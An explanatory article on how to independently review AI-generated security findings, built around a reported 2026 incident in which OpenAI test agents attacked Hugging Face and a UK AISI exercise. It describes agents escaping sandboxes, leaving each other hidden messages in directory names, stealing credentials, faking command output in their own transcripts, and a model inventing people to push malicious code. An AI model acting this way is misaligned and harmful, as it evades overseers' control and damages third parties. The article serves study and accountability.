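# Independent review of AI-generated security findings: checking counts, testing explanations and recording retractions

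## Security findings made by AI and why they get a second review

AI systems can examine software, or the records that an attack left behind, and report security findings. A *finding* is any claim about security that can be true or false, such as that a particular flaw in a program is exploitable or that an intruder used a particular account. "This network needs better protection" is advice rather than a finding, because no record or experiment could show it to be false. The *first analysis* is the automated or AI-assisted work that produced the findings. In an independent review, a *second reviewer* tests whether the findings are right. The second reviewer can be a person, team or system that had no part in the first analysis.

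AI models make mistakes, and that alone justifies a second review of their security findings. The models also often produce more findings than the people who asked for them can read, and some of those findings end up in public reports, where journalists and customers take them as settled.

### Where the findings come from

Some findings come from searching code for flaws. A model reads a program's source code, or runs the program on hostile input, and lists the places where an attacker could make the program do something its owner never intended. OpenAI used its own models this way to look for vulnerabilities in its critical infrastructure after an attack in July 2026, according to its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published that August.

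An AI-generated security finding usually contains two claims, that the flaw exists and that somebody could exploit it, and the second can be false even when the first is true. In the benchmark ExploitGym, for example, an AI agent is given a known vulnerability and has to build a working attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) cites an estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the benchmark's target programs are impossible to exploit through the vulnerability specified. The benchmark's developers did not intend this, but it is hard to tell in advance whether a vulnerability can be exploited.

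The most direct test is *reproduction*, making the claimed effect happen again from the evidence supplied. OpenAI and JFrog, which makes the software repository Artifactory, did this after OpenAI's agents broke into Artifactory through flaws that JFrog did not know about. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog credited OpenAI staff with eight separate vulnerabilities in its release notes for one later version.

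Other findings come from using logs, the files in which computers record events, to reconstruct a break-in. The analyst, human or AI, has to decide which entries belong to the intruder, decode whatever the intruder disguised, put the events in order and work out what the intruder reached. Some of the findings that matter most to customers are negative. For example, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other people, wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site. The reliability of such a statement depends on the logs and on how well the analyst read them, because an analyst who overlooks an action will report the same thing as if it had never happened.

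Investigators also use AI to review the transcripts of AI agents, which are models that work through tasks on their own with tools such as a command line. A transcript holds the commands the agent ran and, where the developer keeps it, the chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before acting. To learn how many agents behaved in a certain way, an investigator has another model answer the same question about every transcript and counts the yes answers. The count depends heavily on the question's wording. Wijk and colleagues ran such a classifier over agents connected with the July attack and found that at least 20 per cent had expressed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. Their earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and included some other kinds of tampering, were around 50 per cent.

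### Precision and completeness

A reported finding that turns out to be untrue is a *false positive*. A true case that the first analysis failed to report is a *false negative*. Suppose an AI tool examines a program made up of 1,000 functions (small self-contained blocks of code), and 60 of them really do contain a flaw. With numbers invented for the purpose, the result might look like this:

| | Flaw present | No flaw present | Total |
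|---|---|---|---|
| Tool reported a flaw | 40 | 10 (false positives) | 50 |
| Tool reported nothing | 20 (false negatives) | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

*Precision* is the share of reported findings that are true. Here it is 40 out of 50, or 80 per cent. *Completeness*, which machine-learning researchers call recall, is the share of the true cases that the first analysis captured: 40 out of 60, or about 67 per cent. In symbols, with TP for the true findings, FP for the false positives and FN for the false negatives:

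precision = TP / (TP + FP)

completeness = TP / (TP + FN)

Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for either. The tool classified 970 of the 1,000 functions correctly, but a tool that never reported anything would have classified 940 correctly.

The *headline count*, the number readers remember from a report, is 50 in this example, which is close to the true 60 partly by luck. With ten more false alarms, the count would have been exactly right, even though a third of the listed findings would have been false and a third of the real flaws would still have been missing. A correct total is therefore weak evidence that the list is accurate.

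Precision also depends on how common flaws are in the code, so a figure from one code base is a poor guide to precision on another. Suppose people run the same tool on a better-written program in which only 6 functions out of 1,000 have a flaw. If the tool still catches two thirds of the flawed functions and raises a false alarm on about 1 per cent of the clean ones, it will report 4 flawed functions and about 11 clean ones. Its precision falls from 80 per cent to roughly 27 per cent.

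The two measures require very different work from a reviewer. A patient reviewer can check all 50 reported findings, but nobody has a list of the 20 missed flaws, so estimating completeness takes evidence from outside the first analysis. Wijk and colleagues faced this problem with a search for faked command output, which flagged 96 transcripts. They knew the search had missed some only because they had come across more cases in other ways.

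### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

The victim, the operator of the attacking agents and outside investigators all published accounts of the July attack. It began inside OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which was running ExploitGym on its models with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full capabilities. Two models took part in the attack: GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and an unreleased research model, which carried out most of it. The agents were supposed to work in sandboxes, sealed environments that kept them off the open internet and apart from one another.

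According to OpenAI's technical report, agents started escaping on 8 July through a flaw in Artifactory, which supplied them with software packages. They also used Artifactory to leave each other messages in directory names. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the others. On 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers return their own internal files, including credentials, when they processed it. Later that day agents were running their own commands on those servers. In under 13 hours they went from one server process to administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of machines managed together. The intrusion ended on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut the agents off.

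Hugging Face published first, on 16 July, describing an attack by an autonomous AI agent system and saying it did not know which model was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. OpenAI's staff began searching their own systems only on 19 July, after an alert. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and its investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account. This is strong evidence of who was responsible, because the two companies had collected their records separately and the same details appeared in both.

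OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the intrusion on 21 July. Fortune (2026), citing the company's post, reported that day that the models were being tested for their hacking abilities and had correctly worked out that Hugging Face held the solutions. Hugging Face published a much longer technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reprinted its summary, in which the company counted about 17,600 recovered attacker actions between 9 and 13 July and stated that the only customer content the intruder accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a related benchmark. In *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the technology firm noze praised the timeline's detail but noted that it was still the victim's own account and lacked independent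 forensic confirmation.

OpenAI added to its post on 29 July that the security company CrowdStrike was helping to validate its understanding of events, and that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, was assessing the models' behaviour with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In August OpenAI gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference, and Willison compiled a timeline from it. Fuller reports followed on 26 August, when OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood published their investigation the same day. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

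On 25 September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reported a large number of agent behaviours that no earlier account had described. Eight outside researchers built it from traces the agents had left in public places. The earlier accounts also differ among themselves. Hugging Face wrote in July of "the agent", while METR later counted hundreds. Hugging Face thought the agents were trying to steal the test's answers, while METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

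### Why people handed the reading to AI

Hugging Face had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events while it was still cleaning up after the intrusion. It gave the whole log to *analysis agents*, AI models that use tools on their own to read data and report what it contains. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company estimated that this took hours, compared with days by the usual methods. Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that most of the intruder's actions had failed, but finding the ones that worked still required reading the failures.

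Much of the traffic in the logs was also unreadable, because the intruder had cut its data into pieces and encrypted and compressed them. According to noze's summary of the timeline, a simple scan of the logs recovered 25 per cent of the stolen secrets, and reproducing the encryption key recovered four times as many. An analyst who stopped at the simple scan would have missed three quarters of the secrets.

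Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because a request to decode an attack looks much like a request to carry one out. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, and used it on its own machines. This also meant that it didn't have to send the stolen credentials to an outside provider.

METR and Redwood had far more material to review. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and 1.2 million entries from the message board, which came to more than 70,000 separate messages and files. Three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Even if every transcript were only that long, one person would need about 65,000 hours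 to read them all, or more than thirty years of full-time work.

The team gave the job to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and used about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI supplied for free. OpenAI also raised the agents' processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. An OpenAI researcher helped the team look into another 18.8 million entries from the same store, and they again relied on a random sample that GPT-5.6 Sol had selected.

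Delegating the analysis to AI agents shifted the bottleneck to checking their work. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, much of it hard to follow, and the investigators acknowledged that they had to defer to the agents to a substantial extent. They thought a careful human with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but no human had that time. A second reviewer can rarely repeat an analysis of this size by hand, and so has to choose checks that are practical to run and that target the errors the first analysis is likely to contain.

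### How a first analysis goes wrong

Five kinds of error come up again and again, and each calls for its own check.

- Double counting: one item enters the total twice, as would have happened had METR added its overlapping sets of about 285 and 1,196 transcripts instead of counting some 1,300 distinct ones. A recount from the raw records, with a fixed rule for what makes one item, catches it.
- Missing data: the analysis skips part of the record, as when an analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft METR figure. The reviewer takes cases known from another source and looks for them in the results.
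- Invented detail: the model reports something the record does not contain, such as the differences between two datasets that another of METR's agents made up. Tracing each claim back to the log line or transcript behind it exposes this.
- Inflated *severity*, meaning the harm that a finding would allow if true: a real but unusable flaw gets a high score. Reproduction under realistic conditions shows what an attacker could actually do with it.
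- A story settled too early: METR's team at first took the word "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages for a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. The remedy is to write down the rival explanations and look for *diagnostic evidence*, which is more likely under one of them than under another.

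## What makes a second reviewer independent

All of those checks need evidence, and the people whose work is under review usually hold it. A second reviewer's access to that evidence limits what they can find, and trust in the result should depend on who else influenced it.

### Three depths of review

The shallowest kind of review is reading the finished report and asking whether its argument holds together. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed a report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, this way in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's report and called their review relatively lightweight. A careful reader can notice that two totals clash, that a conclusion goes further than its evidence or that nobody considered an obvious alternative. A well-written mistake is much harder to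 spot this way. Someone who read only the write-up of the dataset differences that METR's analysis agent invented would have had little reason to doubt them.

A reviewer can also rerun the analysis on the same data, as OpenAI did with METR's work. METR had sampled 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the agents that wrote them, to learn how much of the activity its transcripts covered. OpenAI repeated this with 2,000 messages and also found that most of the activity was missing from the transcripts METR had at the time. Rerunning an analysis exposes bugs, unlucky samples and details that a model invented and is unlikely to invent again in the same form. But a rerun keeps every decision made before the analysis began. If the original search used too narrow a definition of an attack, the rerun will miss the same cases.

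In the deepest form of review, the reviewer starts from the raw data and decides independently what to count and how. METR came close to this with the message board, for which OpenAI first supplied about 150,000 reconstructed entries and later the full dump of 1.2 million. Even so, a reviewer can only work with the records that survive. By 19 July, agents had administrator permissions on the machines that ran the message board, so they could have changed or deleted messages before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues thought this was unlikely to have made a material difference but could not rule it out.

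The three depths differ in how well they deal with the five common errors:

| Error | Reading the report | Rerunning the analysis | Starting from raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double counting | Only if the published subtotals clash | Not if the rerun uses the same counting rule | Yes, with a clear rule for what makes one item |
| Missing data | Rarely | Only if the analysis dropped it along the way | Yes, where the records survive |
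| Invented detail | Only if it is implausible | Often | Yes, by tracing it to the record |
| Inflated severity | Sometimes, if the reasoning is shown | Rarely, because the assumptions stay the same | Only if the reviewer also attempts reproduction |
| A story settled too early | Sometimes | Rarely | Often, unless the reviewer starts out believing the story |

Most published reviews check some findings more thoroughly than others. A team might recount the number behind one finding from the logs, rerun the analysis for another and accept a third without checking it. Readers therefore learn little from the label "independently reviewed" unless the reviewer states how each finding was checked.

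### The terms of the METR and Redwood investigation

A reviewer with plenty of raw data can still be influenced by whoever chooses the data, pays for the work, sets the questions, decides whether the reviewer sees the first conclusion, or has the final say on publication. The same reviewer can be independent in some of these respects but not others. METR and Redwood published enough about their terms at OpenAI for outsiders to examine them one by one.

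The two sides agreed on seven questions on 29 July. The investigators were to establish:

- which models took part in the attack
- what instructions the agents had
- what the agents did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they took steps to conceal their actions
- whether they collaborated
- whether the nature of ExploitGym contributed to their behaviour.

The first six questions closely resemble ones METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI requested the seventh, which is the only one whose answer could shift some of the blame from the models to the test. The question was reasonable, and the investigators in effect answered yes, because so many of the tasks were impossible.

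Under the agreement, the investigators were not to assess whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, how it arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The agreement also excluded the extent of the security compromise and OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to fix the problem. OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, explaining that agents first gained administrator access to Artifactory on the first date and made their last meaningful attack on Hugging Face on the second. But agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and they compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI remains the main source for what happened inside the company that week.

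OpenAI also supplied the data. The investigators had no direct access to its infrastructure and had to request datasets. They started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI selected, received roughly 200 more during the first visit, and got the full message dump late on the visit's last day. In their first report, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions. They then proposed a broader set of data, but said they would publish without it if they could describe the gap. OpenAI at first chose to have them publish without it, because assembling everything would have taken substantial extra time. It gave the investigators about 1,200 more transcripts, including some they already had, only after they reported that most of the relevant activity was probably still missing.

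The investigation was planned for two days on the premises but took six. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had managed to fake command output in their own transcripts. This became one of the published report's three main conclusions, and the investigators would probably have missed it if they had stopped after two days.

The investigators were never able to question the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack, so they could not test whether it would behave the same way again in a similar situation. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either.

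METR took no payment, in line with its standard policy, but it accepted roughly $400,000 in free computing credits, which the policy allows. The credits were not income, but they meant that a model from OpenAI, the company under review, did most of the reading. OpenAI also switched off its safety filters for the team, an exception no outsider could have bought. The filters had at first interfered with the analysis, much as commercial models' filters had blocked Hugging Face.

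The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, but they knew something of OpenAI's views because they interviewed nine of its researchers in some depth and asked for their impressions of the agents' behaviour. OpenAI also acknowledged that the outside assessment had informed its own analysis. Agreement between the two August reports is therefore weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be.

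OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the investigators' report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The private version had more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI removed some context about how the unreleased model was trained and used. It also commented on several drafts, and the investigators made corrections and changes to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. That statement helps readers tell whether the redactions were harmless or damaging, but they still have to take the investigators' word for it.

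Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that METR needs good working relationships with AI companies, and that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They wrote that this pressure affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but that they stood by their substantive claims. They didn't say which passages were affected. By their description, the pressure bears more on tone, emphasis and omissions than on figures such as the count of 1,200 agents, so a sceptical reader could reasonably trust the report's numbers more than its descriptions and emphasis.

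### The comparison with accident investigation

Some critics have argued that a report produced on these terms should not be called independent. They mostly object to OpenAI's power over the arrangement. The company could have refused to give anyone access, it could refuse next time, and it gets credit for inviting scrutiny.

The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, can subpoena records and publishes its own conclusions. Airlines and manufacturers help establish the facts because they know the aircraft best, but the board does the analysis without them. Companies cannot limit which questions the board investigates or remove parts of its final report.

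The terms also fell short of what METR had asked for in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted outside investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. It also wanted them to interview staff, see complete transcripts or the environments needed to reconstruct an incident, and search the training data for earlier examples. Its most demanding suggestion was to remove parts of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changed. At OpenAI, the investigators got interviews and, eventually, most of the relevant transcripts, but they could not run the main model, and the role of training was out of scope.

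The main reason to accept such terms is speed. A full investigation could take weeks or months, as METR acknowledged, but a narrower one can establish basic facts much sooner. The investigators arrived at OpenAI eight days after it disclosed its part in the intrusion, and they published four weeks after that. OpenAI was still working out what had happened, so the team could ask for data and question the staff looking into it. OpenAI also voluntarily expanded their access, from two days to six and from 80 transcripts to about 1,300, because the investigators kept saying what was missing. A team that insisted on the powers of a crash investigator might have got nothing, since OpenAI was free to refuse.

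The critics are right about the investigators' powers, but it doesn't follow that the findings are unreliable. The investigators published many findings that were unflattering to OpenAI, including that agents knew the attack was out of scope and very rarely held back. The more serious weakness is that outsiders were not allowed to examine some of the evidence. They can test a published claim against Hugging Face's logs or the traces that agents left in public, but they have much less evidence about OpenAI's safeguards or how it trained the model. A fast voluntary review would be easier to defend if it were followed by a slower investigation that the company could not restrict.

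### CrowdStrike's validation and the UK's promised review

OpenAI's second outside check came from CrowdStrike. In the introduction to its technical report, OpenAI wrote that it had engaged external advisers, including CrowdStrike, to validate key findings and help identify changes that would reduce future risk. CrowdStrike was therefore both testing its client's account and advising that client. OpenAI did not specify in the introduction which findings CrowdStrike tested, what data it used or whether it disagreed with anything. CrowdStrike may well have examined security in more depth than METR, whose terms excluded it. But "validate" could describe any of the three depths of review, and readers can't give the word much weight without knowing which one it was.

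The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was in a similar position to OpenAI that month. It had been running a hacking exercise with internet access on and the developers' safety filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, and 17 of them came from one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

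AISI investigated its own test, combining automated scans of the transcripts with manual analysis by experts. It also said it planned to work with METR on an independent third-party review, whose scope the two were still settling. METR does not appear to have published such a review by late October 2026. The Decoder noted that METR already works with AISI, so it would not be a complete outsider.

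Two other investigations appeared on 23 October, one from AISI and one from Anthropic. AISI (2026) described Anthropic's analysis as independently performed. It was independent of AISI's, but both organisations had an interest in the outcome. AISI had designed the test and left the internet connection open, so it would look better if the model were mainly at fault. Anthropic had trained the model and would look better if the test were mainly at fault. Agreement between them on a disputed point is therefore stronger evidence than agreement between two parties with the same interest.

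Agreement between Anthropic and AISI is weaker evidence on the basic counts, because both relied on records of the same runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) put the number of Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions at nine out of 43. That fits AISI's total of ten, since the tenth involved an OpenAI model. But if AISI's records left something out, both counts could be wrong.

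AISI's researchers could also run the model again, which METR could not. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put Mythos 5 through simulated copies of the original exercise. As in the real incident, it frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Rereading the July transcripts could not have produced that second result, because nobody had asked the model that question at the time.

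XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that the two organisations both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The possible reasons were that training had improved or that the newer models could tell they were being evaluated. Readers can see that this question is unsettled, which a single joint report might not have shown them. A METR review would still be useful, because METR neither ran the test nor built the model.

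### Blind verification

Everyone in these cases knew what somebody else had already concluded. Forensic laboratories can avoid this through blind verification, in which a second examiner repeats the work without knowing the first examiner's answer. A colleague gives the second examiner the original item and the question, and the second examiner writes down a conclusion before anyone compares the two answers. If they differ, the laboratory records and investigates the difference.

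The procedure is easy to spoil. If a laboratory sends only its positive matches for checking, the second examiner knows the first answer as soon as the item arrives, so the laboratory has to send negative and inconclusive results as well. Background about the case can also reveal the first answer. An examiner who hears that the suspect has confessed can guess what the first examiner found, so stricter versions of the procedure also withhold any facts that the task doesn't require.

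What examiners are told about a case can influence what they find even in digital evidence, where a file is either on a disk or it isn't. For *A hierarchy of expert performance (HEP) applied to digital forensics* (2021), Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror gave 53 digital forensic examiners the same evidence file. Some examiners got no background on the case, while others got information that pointed towards the suspect's guilt or innocence. The examiners who had reason to think the suspect innocent found the fewest traces of evidence.

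The experiment divided 53 people among several versions of the background, so the groups were small. It is better evidence that context can change what examiners find than of how large the effect usually is. The result is worrying for reviewers because the background affected the search itself. If the first examiner never noticed a trace, it won't be in the report, and a second reviewer who reads only the report can't add it.

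Sunde and Dror also found that examiners with the same background often disagreed with one another about what was there and what it meant. Blinding can't prevent such disagreement, so when two blind reviewers reach different answers, the cause may be ordinary inconsistency rather than bias in either of them. Finding out which takes a third reviewer or a more precise question.

The METR and Redwood investigation was not blind. The investigators knew Hugging Face's view of the agents' motive and had heard the impressions of OpenAI's researchers. They still disagreed with Hugging Face about the motive, which is reassuring on that question. Their disagreement doesn't show whether the earlier accounts influenced them on points where they agreed.

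Blind checking would be practical for many of the findings in an incident like this. To test the claim that about 700 agents joined the attack, for example, a coordinator could randomly sample transcripts both from agents the first analysis counted as joining and from agents it did not. The second reviewer would get the transcripts and a written definition of joining, without the labels, and would record an answer for each transcript before seeing the first analysis. This check would need no more access than METR already had.

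The reviewer would still need background, because Wijk and colleagues found the agents' messages hard to interpret without extensive surrounding context. A reviewer who saw one terse message on its own would often have to guess what it meant. The coordinator should therefore supply the neighbouring messages and explain the agents' jargon, but leave out the first analyst's label and summary.

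## Recounting a headline number

To check whether about 700 agents joined the attack, a reviewer first has to know what counts as joining. Every headline count needs a definition of what it counts. Most of the apparent contradictions among several published numbers about the July intrusion disappear once each number is given with its definition.

### The procedure

A recount has six steps:

1. Write the claim as a full sentence with a unit (what counts as one), a population (which records or agents could have counted) and a time window.
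2. Find the query, meaning the search, script or AI prompt that turned the records into the number. Its rules may be broader or narrower than the sentence.
3. Remove duplicates, using a fixed rule for when two records describe the same item.
4. Recompute the number by a second route, preferably from records that somebody else collected.
5. Reconcile the two results by splitting the difference into named parts that add up to it. Any remainder goes into the report as unexplained.
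6. Where reasonable definitions give different numbers, publish a range and say which definition belongs to each end.

Wijk and colleagues wrote that three hours after the first message on the message board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 non-file messages. Anyone with the data could check that claim. "Agents quickly sent thousands of messages" would be much harder to check, because readers wouldn't know whether a file that an agent sent in 500 pieces counts as one message or 500.

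### Hugging Face's 17,613 actions

Hugging Face usually rounds its count of attacker actions to 17,600, but Hugging Face also published an animated replay of the intrusion with the exact total, 17,613. noze listed the daily figures from the company's timeline:

| Day | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Escaping OpenAI's sandbox and setting up a command channel |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
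| 11 July | 7,677 | Breaking into Hugging Face's clusters and network |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Moving through the internal network with stolen credentials |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, keeping access and cleaning up |
| Total | 17,613 | |

The five daily figures add up exactly to the total. This rules out a missing day or an addition error, but it is a weak test because the daily figures and the total come from the same list. If the list contained an action twice, both would include it twice.

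According to the summary that Schneier reprinted, the list includes only the actions that Hugging Face could recover from the logs of a code sandbox the attacker used. The sandbox belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and the agents had hacked it to use as a staging ground. Hugging Face matched the actions to shell commands (typed instructions to a computer) and to evaluation submissions, and compared them with its own platform's logs. The full claim is that between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, the attacker took 17,613 actions that Hugging Face could recover from the sandbox's logs.

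The count is therefore a minimum. It may leave out actions agents took from OpenAI's own machines without going through the sandbox, as well as anything lost from the logs. A second method would be to count the same commands in the agents' transcripts, which OpenAI holds.

The count also starts well before the agents got into Hugging Face. In a passage from *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quoted by skybrian, the company said the attacker was inside its infrastructure for roughly two and a half days. That fits the evidence from OpenAI's side. Wijk and colleagues dated the first successful malicious dataset to about 04:40 on 11 July, 57.5 hours before the last action on Hugging Face's list.

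A count of only the actions after the break-in would leave out 9 and 10 July. That removes 4,914 actions and leaves 12,699, or slightly fewer, since the first hours of 11 July also came before the break-in. So 17,613 can be a correct count of the attacker's recovered actions, but it is too high as a count of actions inside Hugging Face.

Hugging Face also grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters, an average of 2.8 actions each. If a cluster holds repeated attempts at the same thing, the number of clusters better reflects how many different things the attacker tried, while the number of actions is a better measure of how busy it was. Anyone comparing this intrusion with another would need to know whether the other victim counted actions or clusters.

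The earliest wording, in Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July, was looser. It referred to "tens of thousands of automated actions" and, in the same sentence, to a log with more than 17,000 recorded events. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) repeated the larger figure. Taken literally, tens of thousands means at least 20,000. Hugging Face may have meant all the attacker's actions, only some of which were logged, or it may have rounded up generously. Unless the company explains how it reached the larger figure, a reviewer should use the recorded one, because it can be checked against the log.

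### From 1.2 million rows to 70,000 messages

The message board shows how much a count can change with the unit. Agents used directory names as messages and started them with "zz", probably because their tool for reading the board listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, which put "zz" at the top. A search for that prefix in OpenAI's copy of the board returns 1,200,597 rows.

That figure is exact, but it's a poor measure of how much the agents communicated. Directory names have a character limit, so agents sharing a file split it into pieces and posted each one as its own row. A long file is therefore counted as hundreds or thousands of messages.

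Wijk and colleagues therefore had to reassemble the files. They used search patterns to find rows that shared a prefix and carried sequence numbers, arranged the pieces in order and tried to decode the result. This produced 4,489 readable files. Another 1,366 showed clear signs of being files but had missing or damaged pieces. Together these 5,855 files took up 1,048,169 rows, or 87 per cent of the total, an average of 179 rows per file.

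The team found another 918 groups of rows that looked somewhat like files but lacked clear evidence, and left them uncategorised. Counting all of them as files would have raised the total to 6,773, although the team thought there were only a few hundred extra files.

The count also depends on the time window. The copy of the board runs to 19 July, but the investigation covered only the period up to 13 July. Restricting the count to 7–13 July removes about 82,000 rows. Nearly all of them are pieces of files or uncategorised rows, and only 389 are messages that the team had categorised.

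Even after the team had joined the files and cut the data to the right week, several totals were possible:

| Count | What it includes |
|---|---|
| 1,118,435 | All rows beginning with "zz", 7–13 July |
| About 110,000 | Messages in a separate database that the team built from transcripts |
| 75,449 | All categorised non-file entries, plus files, 7–13 July |
| 70,288 | All categorised non-file entries, without files, 7–13 July |
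| 68,524 | Information, questions and results, plus files, 7–13 July |
| 63,363 | Information, questions and results, without files, 7–13 July |

The report's headline figure was "over 70,000 messages and files", while its description of the data gives about 63,000 non-file messages. The exact counts are 70,288 and 63,363, and the team's category table accounts for the difference of 6,925 exactly, as 3,115 automated log entries plus 3,810 coordination messages.

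Whether to include those two groups depends on what counts as a message. Many automated log entries came from scripts that agents had left running in the background, so one can reasonably say that no agent wrote them. Coordination messages are harder to exclude, since an agent that posts "HOLD" to make others wait is clearly communicating. The team may have left them out of the 63,363 because it listed them on a separate line. Its note under that table describes the figure as covering messages in any of the content categories, which could be read as including both groups, but the arithmetic works only without them.

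At least two calculations from these figures give "over 70,000 messages and files". One adds the 5,161 files to all 70,288 categorised entries, which gives 75,449. The other adds about 6,000 files to about 63,000 messages, which gives about 69,000, and then includes the few thousand messages and few hundred files that the team believed were still among the uncategorised rows. If the team had published a range, it could have run from about 68,500, using the narrowest definition and excluding uncategorised rows, to nearly 80,000, using the broadest definition and including them.

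The figure of 110,000 came from a different method. To find out what messages meant in context, the team had GPT-5.6 Sol go through the transcripts in stretches as long as the model could read at once. For each stretch, it picked out the five most important messages the agent wrote and the ten most important it read. Matching what one agent wrote with what others read produced about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages. Wijk and colleagues described this as an overcount. They suggested that the same message could enter the database twice when the matching failed, and that some agents tried to post messages that never reached the board, for example because they were too long.

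The team estimated that matches failed about 2 to 10 per cent of the time. If that means 2 to 10 per cent of the database is duplicates, removing them still leaves at least 99,000 messages, so duplicates alone can't explain the lower count of 75,449. The team expected failed posts to be the larger cause, and uncategorised messages on the board would account for some of the rest.

A reviewer with both datasets could test this by picking a few hundred random messages from the larger one and looking for each on the board. If about a third were missing, failed posts would be a good explanation. If nearly all were there, the team's count of the board would probably be too low.

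### How one agent became 1,200

Hugging Face described one agent, while Wijk and colleagues later counted about 1,200. Both counts could be right, because the two groups used "agent" differently. Hugging Face meant the whole system that was attacking it, whereas the investigators meant one run of a model, with its own task and transcript.

Each side used the unit that was easiest to count in its evidence. Hugging Face was reading logs from a sandbox shared by many agents, where commands from several runs could easily look like the work of one attacker. OpenAI had a separate transcript for each run.

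The figure of 1,200 came from a text search. OpenAI searched transcripts of ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July for the name of the board's location in Artifactory followed by "zz". The search matched 1,074 transcripts from the unreleased model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, 1,196 in all. The figure is therefore a count of transcripts that contain a piece of text. Saying that 1,196 agents took part in the board claims slightly more than the search shows, because an agent that only read a few messages would match, just like one that posted hundreds. Wijk and colleagues worked out when each agent first came across the board, first wrote to it and first joined the attack, so separate counts of readers and writers should be possible.

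A reviewer could also count the different handles on the board, since most agents signed their messages with one, such as PHASEONE10841. The investigators were at first unsure whether a handle always belonged to the same agent. More complete transcripts later let them trace almost any message to its writer, and they found that handles usually did refer to one agent. But at least one agent posted under another's name by accident, and 19 agents had published cryptographic keys by the end of 13 July so that others could check who had written their messages. A count of handles would have to allow for agents that posted under another's name by mistake or used more than one name.

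The figure of 700 depends much more on judgement. It comes from using GPT-5.6 Sol as a classifier, with instructions to go through all the transcripts and list entries in which the agent was attacking Hugging Face. The definition also included activity that clearly served the attack, such as searching the internet for exposed Hugging Face credentials, so an agent could count as an attacker without connecting to a Hugging Face server. The investigators also noted that some agents may have joined in only briefly.

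A narrower definition, such as running at least one command on a Hugging Face machine, would probably give a lower number. The classifier could attach a subcategory to each entry it found, so the team may already have had much of what it needed to calculate that number.

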